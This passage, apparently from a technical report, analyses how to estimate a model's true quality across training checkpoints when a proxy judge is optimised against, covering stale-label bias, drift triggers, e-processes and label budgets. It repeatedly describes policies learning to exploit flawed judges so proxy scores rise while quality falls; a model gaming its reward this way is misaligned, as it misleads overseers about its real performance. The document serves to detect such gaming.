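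Han and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error of the chosen window is within a logarithmic factor of the best bound that any window achieves. If the last K periods were alike and everything before them was very different, the method does about as well as if it had been given K. They also analyzed the case of one sample per period and a mean that moves by at most Δ each time. For a window of k periods, the bias is at most about kΔ and the sampling error is about 1/√k. These balance at k ≈ Δ^(−2/3), the same power as in the formula above, and the error is about Δ^(1/3). The method achieves this rate without being given Δ.

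Their experiments used the method to choose between models. In one, the models estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among 118,883 machine-learning preprints, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. With five validation papers a week, the mean excess error was 0.0024 for the adaptive window, 0.0067 for a one-week window and 0.0017 for a 64-week window. In the other, the models predicted apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months, with more abrupt changes. The mean squared error was 0.071 for both the adaptive window and a one-month window, 0.069 for a four-month window and 0.095 for a 256-month limit. In each case a fixed window did better than the adaptive one, but the adaptive window avoided the large losses from a badly chosen length.

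The method for estimating a mean also applies to residuals, because it needs only independent samples within known limits, but sharing prompts between checkpoints breaks that independence. The method for comparing models doesn't apply, because it runs each candidate on old examples. Old labels can't be used to test a new checkpoint that way, because they are for answers an earlier checkpoint wrote.

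The guarantee is also too loose for a run with ten checkpoints and 100 labels at each. With the theorem's constants and a 95% guarantee, the ten-checkpoint average could differ from the latest checkpoint's mean by 0.6 before the method counted the difference as evidence of bias. Han and colleagues used a much smaller allowance for sampling error in their experiments. Even with that allowance, if every sample mean were exactly right and the drift were 0.03, the method would choose a window of eight at the tenth checkpoint, and the error would be 0.106, more than twice that of fresh labels alone. The method can't detect the drift until the bias is larger than the amount by which pooling reduces sampling error. For a run of this size, fixing a window of two in advance is safer.

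The same approach works for quantiles. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) chooses the window by comparing estimated quantiles instead of means. A team could use this method to track how far the proxy overrates the 5% of outputs it overrates most, although estimating an extreme quantile takes more labels than estimating a mean.

Neither method uses trends, which Han and colleagues list as a direction for future work. If the drift is steady, the team could fit a straight line through the mean residuals and use its value at the current checkpoint. With steady drift, a line through five checkpoints has no bias and a standard error of 0.031, slightly better than the best window at a drift of 0.03. A line through ten has a standard error of 0.024. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) supports the general idea. On web text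 that changes over time, forecasting methods that used the dates of the test data picked the best future model more often than a plain average over all dates. But a line lags behind a sudden change. If the residual falls by 0.10 at the latest checkpoint after four stable ones, the estimate from a line through all five falls by 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a window of five.

### Why stale labels tend to overstate quality

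So far the drift could go either way, but training against a proxy tends to push the residual down. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximation that helps to explain why. They treat a training step as changing each output's probability in proportion to its advantage, meaning its proxy score minus the average score for that prompt. The average of any other quantity then changes in proportion to its covariance with the proxy score among answers to the same prompt. They used this to predict changes in an expert's ratings. Applying it to the residual and dividing by the change in the proxy score gives

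change in mean residual ≈ −(1 − slope) × change in mean proxy score,

slope = Cov(human label, proxy) / Var(proxy).

The slope is the average rise in the human label for each extra point of proxy score. If the slope is below 1, the residual falls as the proxy score rises. The running example's yes/no judge has a slope of about 0.6, assuming the relation is the same within each prompt as overall. When training raises its average score by 0.10, human acceptance rises by about 0.06 and the mean residual falls by 0.04. The graded score with a correlation of 0.6 has a slope of about 1, so its mean residual hardly changes at first.

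A team can remove much of this early drift by multiplying the proxy score by the slope before calculating residuals. The tuning weight λ does nearly the same thing, since its best value is close to the slope when N is large. Either adjustment makes pooled labels safer at the start of a run, but the slope changes as training continues.

Ye and Benton observed that change on two tasks, using a Claude model in place of a human expert. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The correlation between proxy and expert ratings fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. Fine-tuning the proxy on new expert feedback raised the correlation again. They ran only one or two seeds per method, and the expert's rating sometimes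 fell while the correlation was still positive, so the approximation is a rough guide. Measuring the correlation cleanly took on the order of 1,000 expert ratings, which is the whole budget in the running example.

The bias is largest when quality is falling. If quality falls while the proxy score rises, the residual must fall by more than the score rises. An estimate that keeps an old residual fixed rises with the score, so it shows an improvement throughout the decline.

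Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded such a decline in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with rewards based on GPT-4o-mini's checks of each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the model's answers to a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. A team that kept subtracting the original 29-point gap from GPT-4o-mini's score would have reported a final quality of 43% instead of 28%.

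If the team had saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints over the 600 steps, the gap would have widened by about 0.017 per checkpoint on average. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points between a peak near step 200 and step 600, or at least 0.03 per checkpoint. The drifts in the example are therefore realistic, although the standard here was another AI judge. For that reason, Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, but they point out that a fixed bias in either judge could not make the two curves move apart.

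Almost all the errors in that experiment were also in one direction. GPT-4o-mini credited many criteria that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar divergence between steps 320 and 460 of one run, where the policy's rating by its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings are on separate scales, so their difference is not a residual.

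### When the gap stays stable or narrows

The residual doesn't have to fall. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats divergence between proxy and target as a possibility to measure, not an inevitable result of stronger optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that raising the proxy score doesn't generally maximise the signed proxy gap (the mean proxy score minus true quality, or the mean residual with its sign reversed), because true quality can rise too. The paper also suggests subtracting the gap at the start of training to separate the proxy's original error from the error training has added, which is the only part that makes old labels misleading.

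In the medical experiment, both scores rose together before the peak. In two of Wang and colleagues' eight set-ups, the model never learned to exploit the flawed judge. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the criteria at each training step, which lowered the average gap late in training in five of the six combinations of model size and subject. For the 8-billion-parameter model on science, leaving out about half the criteria reduced that gap from 37.2 to 29.5 points. The stronger judge's score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, so even there the team would have needed new labels.

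The gap can also narrow, as Wolf and colleagues found over successive rounds when they retrained the reward model on all the labels pooled together. If the proxy had overrated outputs in the early rounds, a residual from those rounds would have understated later quality. Rescoring the old outputs with the new reward model would remove part of that error. The gap can narrow even without retraining if the proxy's scores are too compressed. For example, if a graded score has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6 with the labels, regressing the labels on the score gives a slope of 1.5, so people's ratings initially improve faster than the score.

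The team should therefore estimate the slope before assuming the direction of the bias, and check it again later in the run. If the slope is below 1 and the team hasn't changed the proxy or the raters, old labels probably make the current checkpoint look too good. In that case, a decline in the pooled estimate is fairly strong evidence, because the true decline is probably larger, but the team needs fresh labels to confirm an improvement.

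### Weighting sources by their usefulness

A window weights every label inside it equally and excludes the rest. Several recent estimators instead weight each data source by how much it helps. In *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, all the human labels come from the current target, and the other sources contribute only automatically scored outputs. In one simulation, the three other sources had inputs increasingly different from the target's. After correcting for the difference, the method gave them weights of 42%, 19% and 5%, although the last source was the largest. The variance was 1.73, compared with 3.08 for the labelled target data alone and 3.16 for equal weights, and the intervals still had about 95% coverage.

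If a team can cheaply generate and score 10,000 outputs from the current checkpoint, old outputs without labels add almost nothing. A team with several automatic judges can gain more by weighting them, and *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers the case where the judges differ in cost and quality.

For old human labels, the more relevant method is the data usefulness coefficient, which Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, developed for deciding which data to collect. They model the difference between two populations as many small random changes in how common each kind of case is. These changes add an error that doesn't shrink with more data. For an average, n labels from another source are then worth

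1 / (1/n + s)

labels from the target, where s is the variance of the difference between the two true means divided by the variance of one label. If the mean residual typically differs by 0.03 between checkpoints and single residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, s is 0.0009/0.16, or 0.0056. A hundred stale labels are then worth 64 fresh ones and 1,000 are worth 151. However many there are, they can never be worth more than 178. If the typical difference is 0.10, the limit is 16.

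The model also gives a rule for buying labels. A label from the lower-quality source is the better purchase as long as

(its price / price of a target label) × (s × n + 1)² < 1,

where n is the number the team already has from that source. At equal prices this never holds, so a team should not pay to label old outputs in order to judge a new checkpoint. The rule is more useful for choosing between raters. Suppose crowd workers cost a quarter as much as experts and s is again 0.0056. The team should buy crowd labels until it has about 178 of them and then switch to experts.

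The coefficient measures how much a new source would reduce the excess error of a prediction model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team can estimate it without labels from the averages of many features, such as length, topic and proxy score. Under the random-change model, a large shift in these features predicts a large shift in how they relate to the labels. Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested this by predicting incomes in California from 30 local records and 1,000 from another state. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and records from the first two states gave better predictions. Weighting the local and out-of-state records optimally was never worse on average than pooling them.

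Training against a proxy breaks the main assumption, that the mix of outputs changes at random, because it favours outputs the proxy overrates. An exploit can lower the mean residual by 0.10 while length, topic and most other features stay almost the same. The coefficient would then make the old labels look nearly as good as fresh ones. Zhang and Rothenhäusler leave such adversarial shifts to future work.

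## When should a change in the model trigger new labels?

A team that relabels only when a trigger fires has to choose the trigger before the run. In the running example, it might use 250 labels on the first checkpoint, which gives the mean residual a standard error of 0.025, and keep 750 for later. Some triggers depend only on how far the policy has moved, so they need no new labels. Others require a few new labels to check whether the residual has changed.

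### Too few effective labels

One common trigger is ESS falling below a set fraction of the number of labels. It comes from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that track a changing probability distribution with a large set of random samples, called particles. As the distribution changes, the algorithm reweights the particles, until a few carry most of the weight. It then resamples, which means drawing a new set that copies the heavy particles, drops most of the light ones, and gives every copy the same weight. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2012), in *On adaptive resampling strategies for sequential Monte Carlo methods*, explain that resampling too often leaves fewer distinct particles, so most implementations wait until a measure such as ESS crosses a threshold. According to *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), a common threshold is half the number of particles.

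To borrow this rule, the team computes the importance weight of each labelled output under the new checkpoint, which takes some computing time but no new labels. How often the rule triggers new labels depends on how much the model changes between checkpoints. If each checkpoint shifts the normal feature by 0.5, the effective sample size is 78% after one checkpoint and 37% after two, so a threshold of 50% triggers new labels at checkpoints 3, 5, 7 and 9. With a shift of 0.25, it does so only at checkpoints 5 and 9, and with a shift of 1, at all nine.

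There is nothing special about a threshold of one half. *A practical example for the non-linear Bayesian filtering of model parameters* (2018) calls the choice of threshold "highly problem dependent". *Recursive Adaptive Importance Sampling with Optimal Replenishment* (Würzler Barreto and Hooten, 2026) illustrates this for Bayesian analyses that reweight old parameter samples as new data arrive. In large samples, doubling the data leaves an ESS of at most 87% if the model has one parameter and at most 24% if it has ten.

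A team that reweights its labels can derive the threshold from the precision it needs. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 0.16/0.0025 = 64 effective labels. A team with 250 labels from the first checkpoint should therefore collect new ones when the effective number falls to about 26% of that total, rather than 50%.

As a trigger for new labels, effective sample size (ESS) misses an exploit that is absent from the old labels, while harmless wording changes in long responses may set it off at every checkpoint. It also stays at 100% if the raters receive new instructions but the policy doesn't change.

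### Distance since the last labels

The team can instead relabel when the model's KL divergence from the last labelled checkpoint passes a limit. This also needs no labels and is less sensitive to a few extreme weights. A weight of 2,000 adds 7.6 to a sum of logarithms but 4 million to the sum of squares in the ESS formula. However, no single KL limit matches a given ESS. An ESS of one half corresponds to 0.35 nats for a normal shift and 0.52 nats for best-of-n sampling.

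Training logs usually record the divergence from the starting policy, which can overstate or understate the change between checkpoints. With a steady shift of 0.5 per checkpoint, it rises by 2.1 nats between checkpoints 9 and 10, although the two are only 0.125 nats apart. It can also stay flat while the policy changes a lot. Suppose one checkpoint has shifted one feature by 2, and a later one has lost that shift but moved a second, independent feature by 2. Both are 2 nats from the start but 4 nats from each other. The team therefore has to compare each checkpoint with the last one it labelled.

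The choice of outputs to average over also matters. Del Moral and colleagues describe a related trigger that averages −ln w over the existing samples, which here would be the old outputs. In the unseen-exploit example, this gives only 0.22 nats, whereas averaging ln w over the new policy's outputs gives 1.3 nats.

Even a correctly measured distance provides little information about the residual. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps against a judge with calibrated scores and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The policy changed and its responses grew longer, but the mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout. New labels triggered by distance would only have confirmed the old residual.

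Some other signals that need no new human labels are more directly relevant to when to relabel. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and outputs with unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends tracking KL divergence and behaviours of interest, such as length, formatting or refusals, and recomputing their relation to the score at a later checkpoint. After some changes to the reward model, the policies trained with it moved further from their starting point, and 30-step trial runs ranked those changes incorrectly.

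None of these signals can reveal a change in human judgement. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same point about predictive models in medicine in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Tests for a shift in the inputs assume that the relation between inputs and correct labels has stayed the same, which the monitoring team usually can't verify without a separate test. They therefore test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance, and the performance test needs labels.

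### The price of testing the residual

The direct approach is to label a small random sample from the new checkpoint and test whether its mean residual differs from the old one. If the team knows the old mean exactly, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs

labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / shift² = 7.85 × σ² / shift².

With σ = 0.4, it takes about 125 labels to detect a shift of 0.1 and about 500 to detect a shift of 0.05. A shift as large as the −0.31 that Landesberg and Narayan found for their deliberately unhelpful system would take fewer than 20. The table gives the chance of detection for several sample sizes.

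| Fresh labels | Shift of 0.05 | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 24% | 71% |
| 50 | 14% | 42% | 94% |
| 100 | 24% | 71% | over 99% |
| 250 | 51% | 98% | over 99% |

These figures are optimistic because the old mean has its own sampling error. Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 170 fresh labels if the old mean rests on 500 labels, and about 250 if it rests on 250. If it rests on 125, no number of fresh labels gives 80% power, because the error in the old mean is too large. Using more labels for the first measurement therefore reduces the number that every later test needs.

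If the team worries only about a fall in the residual, it can use a one-sided test, which needs about 100 labels instead of 125. However, this test won't detect when the proxy starts to score the model too low.

A test that doesn't fire is weak evidence that nothing has changed. With 50 labels, the test misses a shift of 0.1 more than half the time, and the team then keeps using a residual that is wrong by 0.1. When the test does fire, the measured shift tends to be too large, because the more extreme samples are the ones that trigger it. If the true shift is −0.1, the 50-label samples that trigger the test give an average shift of −0.15. For an unbiased estimate, the team should use only labels it buys after the test fires.

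A large change on one topic can also be hard to detect in the overall mean. Suppose a policy learns an exploit that works on only one of 20 equally common topics and lowers the residual there by 0.5. The overall mean falls by 0.025, which takes about 2,000 labels to detect. Testing each topic separately, with a stricter significance level for the 20 tests, would take roughly 10 labels per topic, or 200 in all.

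### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the team runs it once and nothing has changed. If the team runs an independent test at each of the nine later checkpoints and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Adding new labels to the old ones and retesting the growing sample also raises the false-alarm rate, to about 19% with ten equally spaced looks. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain eventually. The 5% guarantee applies to a sample size fixed in advance, but if a team stops at the first significant result, its sample size depends on the data.

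In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. A strong language-model judge repeatedly re-scored a fixed set of 200 outputs that already had human labels, and Li tested for a change in the gap between its scores and those labels. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with one re-scoring for every five items. A z-test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated after every re-scoring, raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the figure was 67%.

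The team could make each test stricter. With nine planned tests, a significance level of 0.05/9 for each keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%, but detecting a shift of 0.1 with 80% power then takes about 210 labels per test instead of 125.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process avoids the problem in a different way. It is a running measure of evidence that the team can check after every label, and it works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair if nothing has changed. The team starts with a wealth of 1. Before each new label, it chooses a bet b using only earlier labels, then multiplies its wealth by

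1 + b × (old mean residual − new residual).

Suppose the old mean residual is 0 and the bet b is 0.5. A residual of −0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a residual of +0.4 multiplies it by 0.8. If the true mean is still 0, the average multiplier is 1 for any bet, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If the mean has fallen, low residuals are more common and the wealth tends to grow. The bet must be small enough that no possible residual makes the wealth negative.

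The probability that wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). The team can therefore raise the alarm when wealth reaches 20 and keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%, however often it checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

With σ = 0.4 and a well-chosen bet of about 0.6, a shift of −0.1 multiplies the wealth by about 1.03 per label, so reaching 20 takes roughly 100 labels. A shift of −0.05 takes about 390 labels even with its own best bet, and a shift of −0.3 takes 15 to 20. If the team labels 20 outputs at each checkpoint, it would detect the −0.3 shift within about one checkpoint and the −0.1 shift in about five. Detection would take longer in practice because the team has to learn the right bet from the data.

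Li ran an e-process and the Page–Hinkley test on the same re-scorings as the z-test. Page–Hinkley is a standard change detector that needs drift-free data to set its threshold. Li made two realistic changes to the judge, replacing it with a more lenient model and giving it a stricter prompt. The table shows his results on the first dataset.

| Method | False alarms without a change | Lenient model detected | Strict prompt detected | Median delay for strict prompt |
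|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 138 items |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 530 items |
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 370 items |

The z-test's 73% is low only because it had already raised a false alarm in the other 27% of streams before the change. The e-process controlled false alarms reliably but took longer, needing a median of 74 re-scorings after the change to the strict prompt, compared with about 28 for the z-test.

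Re-scoring needs no new human labels, but it can detect only a change in the judge, and it needs enough outputs. With 50 outputs re-scored a quarter as often, the e-process detected the lenient model in only 7% of runs.

To monitor the policy itself, the team has to apply the e-process to new human labels, which raises two difficulties. The first is that the team only has an estimate of the old mean residual. If that estimate is 0.02 too high, a stable residual looks like a small decline and may eventually set off a false alarm. When Li monitored the output stream, he allowed for this by testing whether quality had fallen by more than 0.05, but that makes small declines harder to detect.

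The second difficulty is that wealth shrinks while the model isn't changing. After 100 labels with no change and a constant bet of 0.6, wealth is typically around 0.06, and a shift of −0.1 then takes about 200 labels to detect instead of 100. Smaller bets at the start reduce this loss, but they also reduce the gains when there is a shift. The team could restart at a wealth of 1 after each relabelling, but it must then divide the 5% false-alarm probability among the starts. If it allows four starts, each must reach a wealth of 80 to raise the alarm, which takes about 150 labels for a shift of −0.1.

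### Labelling faster as evidence grows

A trigger doesn't have to be all or nothing. In another experiment, Li gradually raised the labelling probability as evidence accumulated:

labelling probability = floor + (1 − floor) × wealth / alarm threshold.

The strong judge replaced human raters, and a cheap judge scored every output. Quality fell only for helpfulness in creative writing, and the cheap judge's scores did not show the drop. Costs are relative to using the strong judge on every output.

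On the faint version of this drift, escalating from a floor of 10% missed the change in 53% of runs at a cost of 0.28, and a fixed rate of 20% missed it in 50% of runs at a cost of 0.33, which *Who Drifted* reports as a tie. On the severe version, escalation missed the change in 22% of runs and the fixed rate missed it in 12%, at the same respective costs. Escalation raises the rate only after evidence builds up, and a faint drift produces little evidence when few labels are coming in.

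Escalation saved the most when nothing was wrong, with a cost of 0.24 compared with 0.33. A deployed service keeps the money it saves, but a team with a fixed budget gains only if it finds a better use for the saved labels before the run ends.

Two rules that relied on the cheap judge did worse. One raised the labelling rate whenever the cheap score was near the quality limit. It detected the drift but requested so many labels that its cost was almost 0.9. The other predicted how much evidence each label would provide. Because the cheap judge overrated everything, the prediction was always zero and the labelling rate never rose. A trigger that depends on the cheap judge can fail because the judge's scores are unreliable, which is also why the team needs human labels.

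The experiment also confirmed that watching only the overall mean can miss drift. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the faint drift at fixed rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, while separate monitors for each topic and criterion detected it in about half of runs at 20% and in 73% at 30%.

### Monitoring with one label per step

Proxy scores can reduce the number of human labels needed for monitoring, as they do for estimation. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses them in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The monitor receives one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. A second model predicts the missing labels, and the true labels correct its average error. The monitor tracks the running risk, which is the average loss over all steps so far, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that risk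 exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus a set tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all steps at once, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the monitor is checked continuously, however bad the predictions are.

In the language-model test, a 2-billion-parameter model answered questions that became harder after step 200. The running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at around step 500, and a version that used only the labels raised its alarm at about step 530. In an image-classification test, the risk passed the permitted level at step 600, the monitor raised its alarm at around step 760, and the labels-only version did so at around step 800. A third method, which used no labels, never raised an alarm in that test.

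Better predictions helped more. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the predictor and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. In both cases, the monitor learned a tuning weight λ from the last 60 steps. With λ fixed at 1, the alarms came at steps 461 and 528.

These delays are long for a team with 1,000 labels. At one label per step, the team would have used 300 labels between the questions becoming harder and the alarm at step 500, and the proxy would have saved it about 30 labels. Most of the experiments also allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of runs, and a 5% limit would have delayed the alarms further.

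Part of the delay comes from monitoring running risk, which is suited to detecting persistent problems in a deployed model. In a training run, monitoring running risk would delay the warning of a sudden decline, as pooling old labels does. A team that wants to judge the current checkpoint should therefore monitor recent labels instead.

### When the number of triggers is unknown

*Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) points out that a threshold on effective sample size produces a random number of resampling events. That does little harm in sequential Monte Carlo, where each event only uses computing time. Del Moral and colleagues proved that with enough particles the trigger times almost always match a fixed sequence, although nobody knows that sequence beforehand. A labelling team, however, has to pay for new labels from a fixed budget each time the trigger fires, and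 it doesn't know whether that will happen twice or nine times.

Suppose a team has 750 labels left after the first checkpoint and plans to use 250 each time the trigger fires. If the trigger has an independent one-in-three chance of firing at each of the nine later checkpoints, it fires three times on average, which would use all 750 labels. But the chance of exactly three firings is only 27%. The trigger has a 35% chance of firing more often, in which case the team runs out of labels, and a 38% chance of firing less often, which leaves at least 250 labels unused. Running out is usually worse, because it leaves the late checkpoints unlabelled, and the proxy tends to be least reliable there.

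Collecting fewer labels each time the trigger fires reduces that risk. At 150 labels per firing, the budget covers five firings, and the chance of needing a sixth is about 4%. However, the standard error of each new measurement rises from 0.025 to 0.033, and on average 300 labels are left over at the end.

A pacing rule makes better use of the budget by adjusting each purchase to what remains:

labels to spend now = labels left / (1 + expected number of later firings).

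If the trigger first fires at checkpoint 2, the team expects 8/3 more firings and spends 750/3.67, or about 205 labels. If it fires again at checkpoints 5 and 8, the team spends about 205 each time, which leaves 136 for the last two checkpoints. The rule never overspends, but it can't compensate for a badly wrong forecast. If the trigger fires at every checkpoint, the purchases shrink from 205 labels to 45 by checkpoint 7 and to 5 by checkpoint 10.

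The team therefore needs a reserve as well. It will probably want to measure the final checkpoint whether or not a trigger fires, so it can set aside, say, 150 labels for that checkpoint and pace only the other 600. If the run ends early, the team can use the reserve to better measure the checkpoint it decides to keep. It can use any labels left over at the end on stored outputs of earlier checkpoints.

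A minimum gap between relabellings limits how many there can be. If the team never relabels two checkpoints in a row, the trigger can fire at most four times after the first checkpoint, so each relabelling can use 187 labels. However, a decline immediately after a relabelling will go unmeasured for one checkpoint.

Another way to cap the cost is to schedule label purchases in advance and use the trigger only to cancel them. According to *Resampling Strategy in Sequential Monte Carlo for Constrained Sampling Problems* (2017), Liu and Chen proposed resampling either at preset times or when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold. Würzler Barreto and Hooten combine the two. Their algorithm checks an estimate of the ESS fraction at preset points and draws new samples only if it is too low, so the schedule limits how often it samples and the trigger skips unnecessary draws. They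 proved their main result for sampling at every scheduled point, and whether it holds with the trigger is still open.

In the running example, the team could plan to buy 250 labels at each of checkpoints 4, 7 and 10. If the trigger shows little change at checkpoint 4, the team saves those labels and has 375 for each of the other two. The team can't exceed its budget this way, but it also can't respond to a sudden change at checkpoint 5 until checkpoint 7. Würzler Barreto and Hooten space their points increasingly far apart, because each new observation changes a Bayesian analysis less as the data grow. When a model is trained against a proxy, later changes aren't guaranteed to be smaller, so even spacing is safer.

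### Labels or another response?

When a trigger fires, the team can buy labels, return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the proxy or stop the run. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) designed a controller that makes such choices for deployed classifiers under a fixed label budget. They gave each action a cost in common units: 0.05 for a label, 0.2 for recalibration, 1.5 for a rollback to an earlier model and 12 for retraining. A rollback therefore costs the same as 30 labels, and retraining the same as 240. The researchers chose these costs themselves, so a training team would have to substitute its own.

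The controller first uses signals that need no labels, such as changes in the inputs and in the model's uncertainty, to estimate what kind of drift is likely. It then labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a limit (20% in the experiments), the controller chooses among lighter actions. If the bound is above the limit, the model passes some cases to a fallback such as human review, and the controller schedules a rollback or retraining. The controller waits a minimum time between these heavier actions. It requests more labels when the signals suggest drift or when the bound is too loose to show whether the error rate is below the limit, and fewer when conditions are stable.

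This rule differs from Zhang and colleagues' monitor, which treats the model as fine until the labels show otherwise. With too few labels, the bound is loose, and a loose bound is enough to trigger a response, so this rule is safer but needs more labels in quiet periods. Suppose a sample shows an error rate of 10%, and the team wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 20%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that holds for any distribution of errors, requires about 150 labels for a single check. A bound that stays valid over repeated checks requires more.

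On a stream of medical images from several hospitals, the controller had no safety violations at a total cost of 24.6. Without the upper bound, it had seven violations at a cost of 18.7, while retraining on a fixed schedule led to nine at a cost of 41.5. On a stream of pictures in different styles, from sketches to photographs, the controller had one violation with the bound and 11 without it. All the tests used image classifiers that were not being trained against a proxy.

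Lamaakal and colleagues' controller doesn't solve the pacing problem, because it compares the benefits and costs of actions only one step ahead. The budget limits its total spending, but the rule doesn't reserve labels for drift that may come later. In a training run, the same comparison could still save labels when a trigger fires. If the team would return to an earlier checkpoint whatever the new labels showed, it should do so at once and keep the labels. If a small fall in the residual would be acceptable but a large one would end the run, 50 labels may be enough to decide, since they give 94% power to detect a shift of 0.2.

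## Which schedule gives the smallest error for the same number of labels?

No published study seems to compare the three schedules on successive checkpoints of a training run. Wolf and colleagues compared pooled labels with the latest ones over four successive policies, but only for training reward models. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that successive checkpoints need comparable measurements because decoding settings, prompt format and software can change scores by themselves. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) reviews the most closely related methods, which are for deciding when to collect labels for a deployed model or when to take another observation from a stream that may have changed. The comparison must therefore rely on calculation, and the figures for the running example are illustrative.

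### Steady movement

We again assume that outputs differ in one normally distributed feature and that training shifts its mean by d at every checkpoint. By the effective-sample-size formula, a label that is j checkpoints old counts as exp(−j²d²) of a fresh one. We also assume that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4 whatever their weights, and that the team knows the weights exactly. The budget counts only human labels, because 10,000 proxy scores per checkpoint add almost no error. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar imbalance. With 5% of answers labelled, about 90% of the variance came from calibrating the judge on those labels.

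The pooled schedule adds the earlier labels to each checkpoint's 100 fresh ones, giving each batch influence in proportion to its precision, so its effective number of labels settles at

100 × (1 + exp(−d²) + exp(−4d²) + exp(−9d²) + …).

The triggered schedule relabels when the last batch falls below half its original value, and divides the 1,000 labels equally among the batches.

| Shift per checkpoint | Fresh labels only | Fresh plus reweighted labels, once settled | Relabelling at half ESS |
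|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.024 (272 effective labels) | 0.025 to 0.035 (four batches of 250) |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.032 (161 effective labels) | 0.028 to 0.039 (five batches of 200) |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 (102 effective labels) | 0.040 (ten batches of 100) |

The trigger fires at every third checkpoint when the shift is 0.4 and at every second checkpoint when it is 0.8. At shifts of about 0.83 or more, it fires at every checkpoint, so the triggered schedule is the same as the fresh-only one.

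Under steady movement, pooling has the smallest error, slightly below the trigger's. At a shift of 0.4, the root-mean-square error over all ten checkpoints is 0.027 with pooling, 0.029 with the trigger and 0.040 with fresh labels only. The trigger does better at the first checkpoint, where it has 250 labels and pooling has 100. If the trigger kept its earlier batches and reweighted them, its average error would fall to 0.028. Its exact threshold hardly matters here, since relabelling every second or every fourth checkpoint gives an error of about 0.030.

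The gap is wider for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Fresh labels give a standard error of 0.057 for a change. Pooling gives 0.018 at a shift of 0.4, because the two checkpoints' estimates share many labels and much of their sampling error cancels. The triggered schedule gives 0.011 and 0.014 for the two steps after each relabelling, then 0.043 for the step that crosses to a new batch. The small errors from pooling and the triggered schedule depend entirely on the weights. If the old labels contain no example of a new exploit, both methods will show little change, with a misleadingly small standard error.

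Chatterjee and Diaconis note that sample sizes based on variance are often much larger than good performance requires, so the table may understate how much old labels help in a typical sample. Other simplifications make the table overstate it, since the most heavily weighted outputs often have unusual residuals too. For long responses, weights computed from the full text probably put most real runs in the last row or beyond, where neither alternative helps. Weights based on a summary of each output could move a run up the table, but might add some bias.

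### Movement in a few jumps

Training can change the policy unevenly. Suppose the policy stays the same for the first seven checkpoints, jumps by 3 before the eighth and again before the ninth, and then stops changing. Each jump makes all earlier labels nearly useless. The trigger fires twice after the first checkpoint, so the team can buy three batches of 333 labels.

| Checkpoint | Fresh labels only | Fresh plus reweighted labels | Triggered |
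|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
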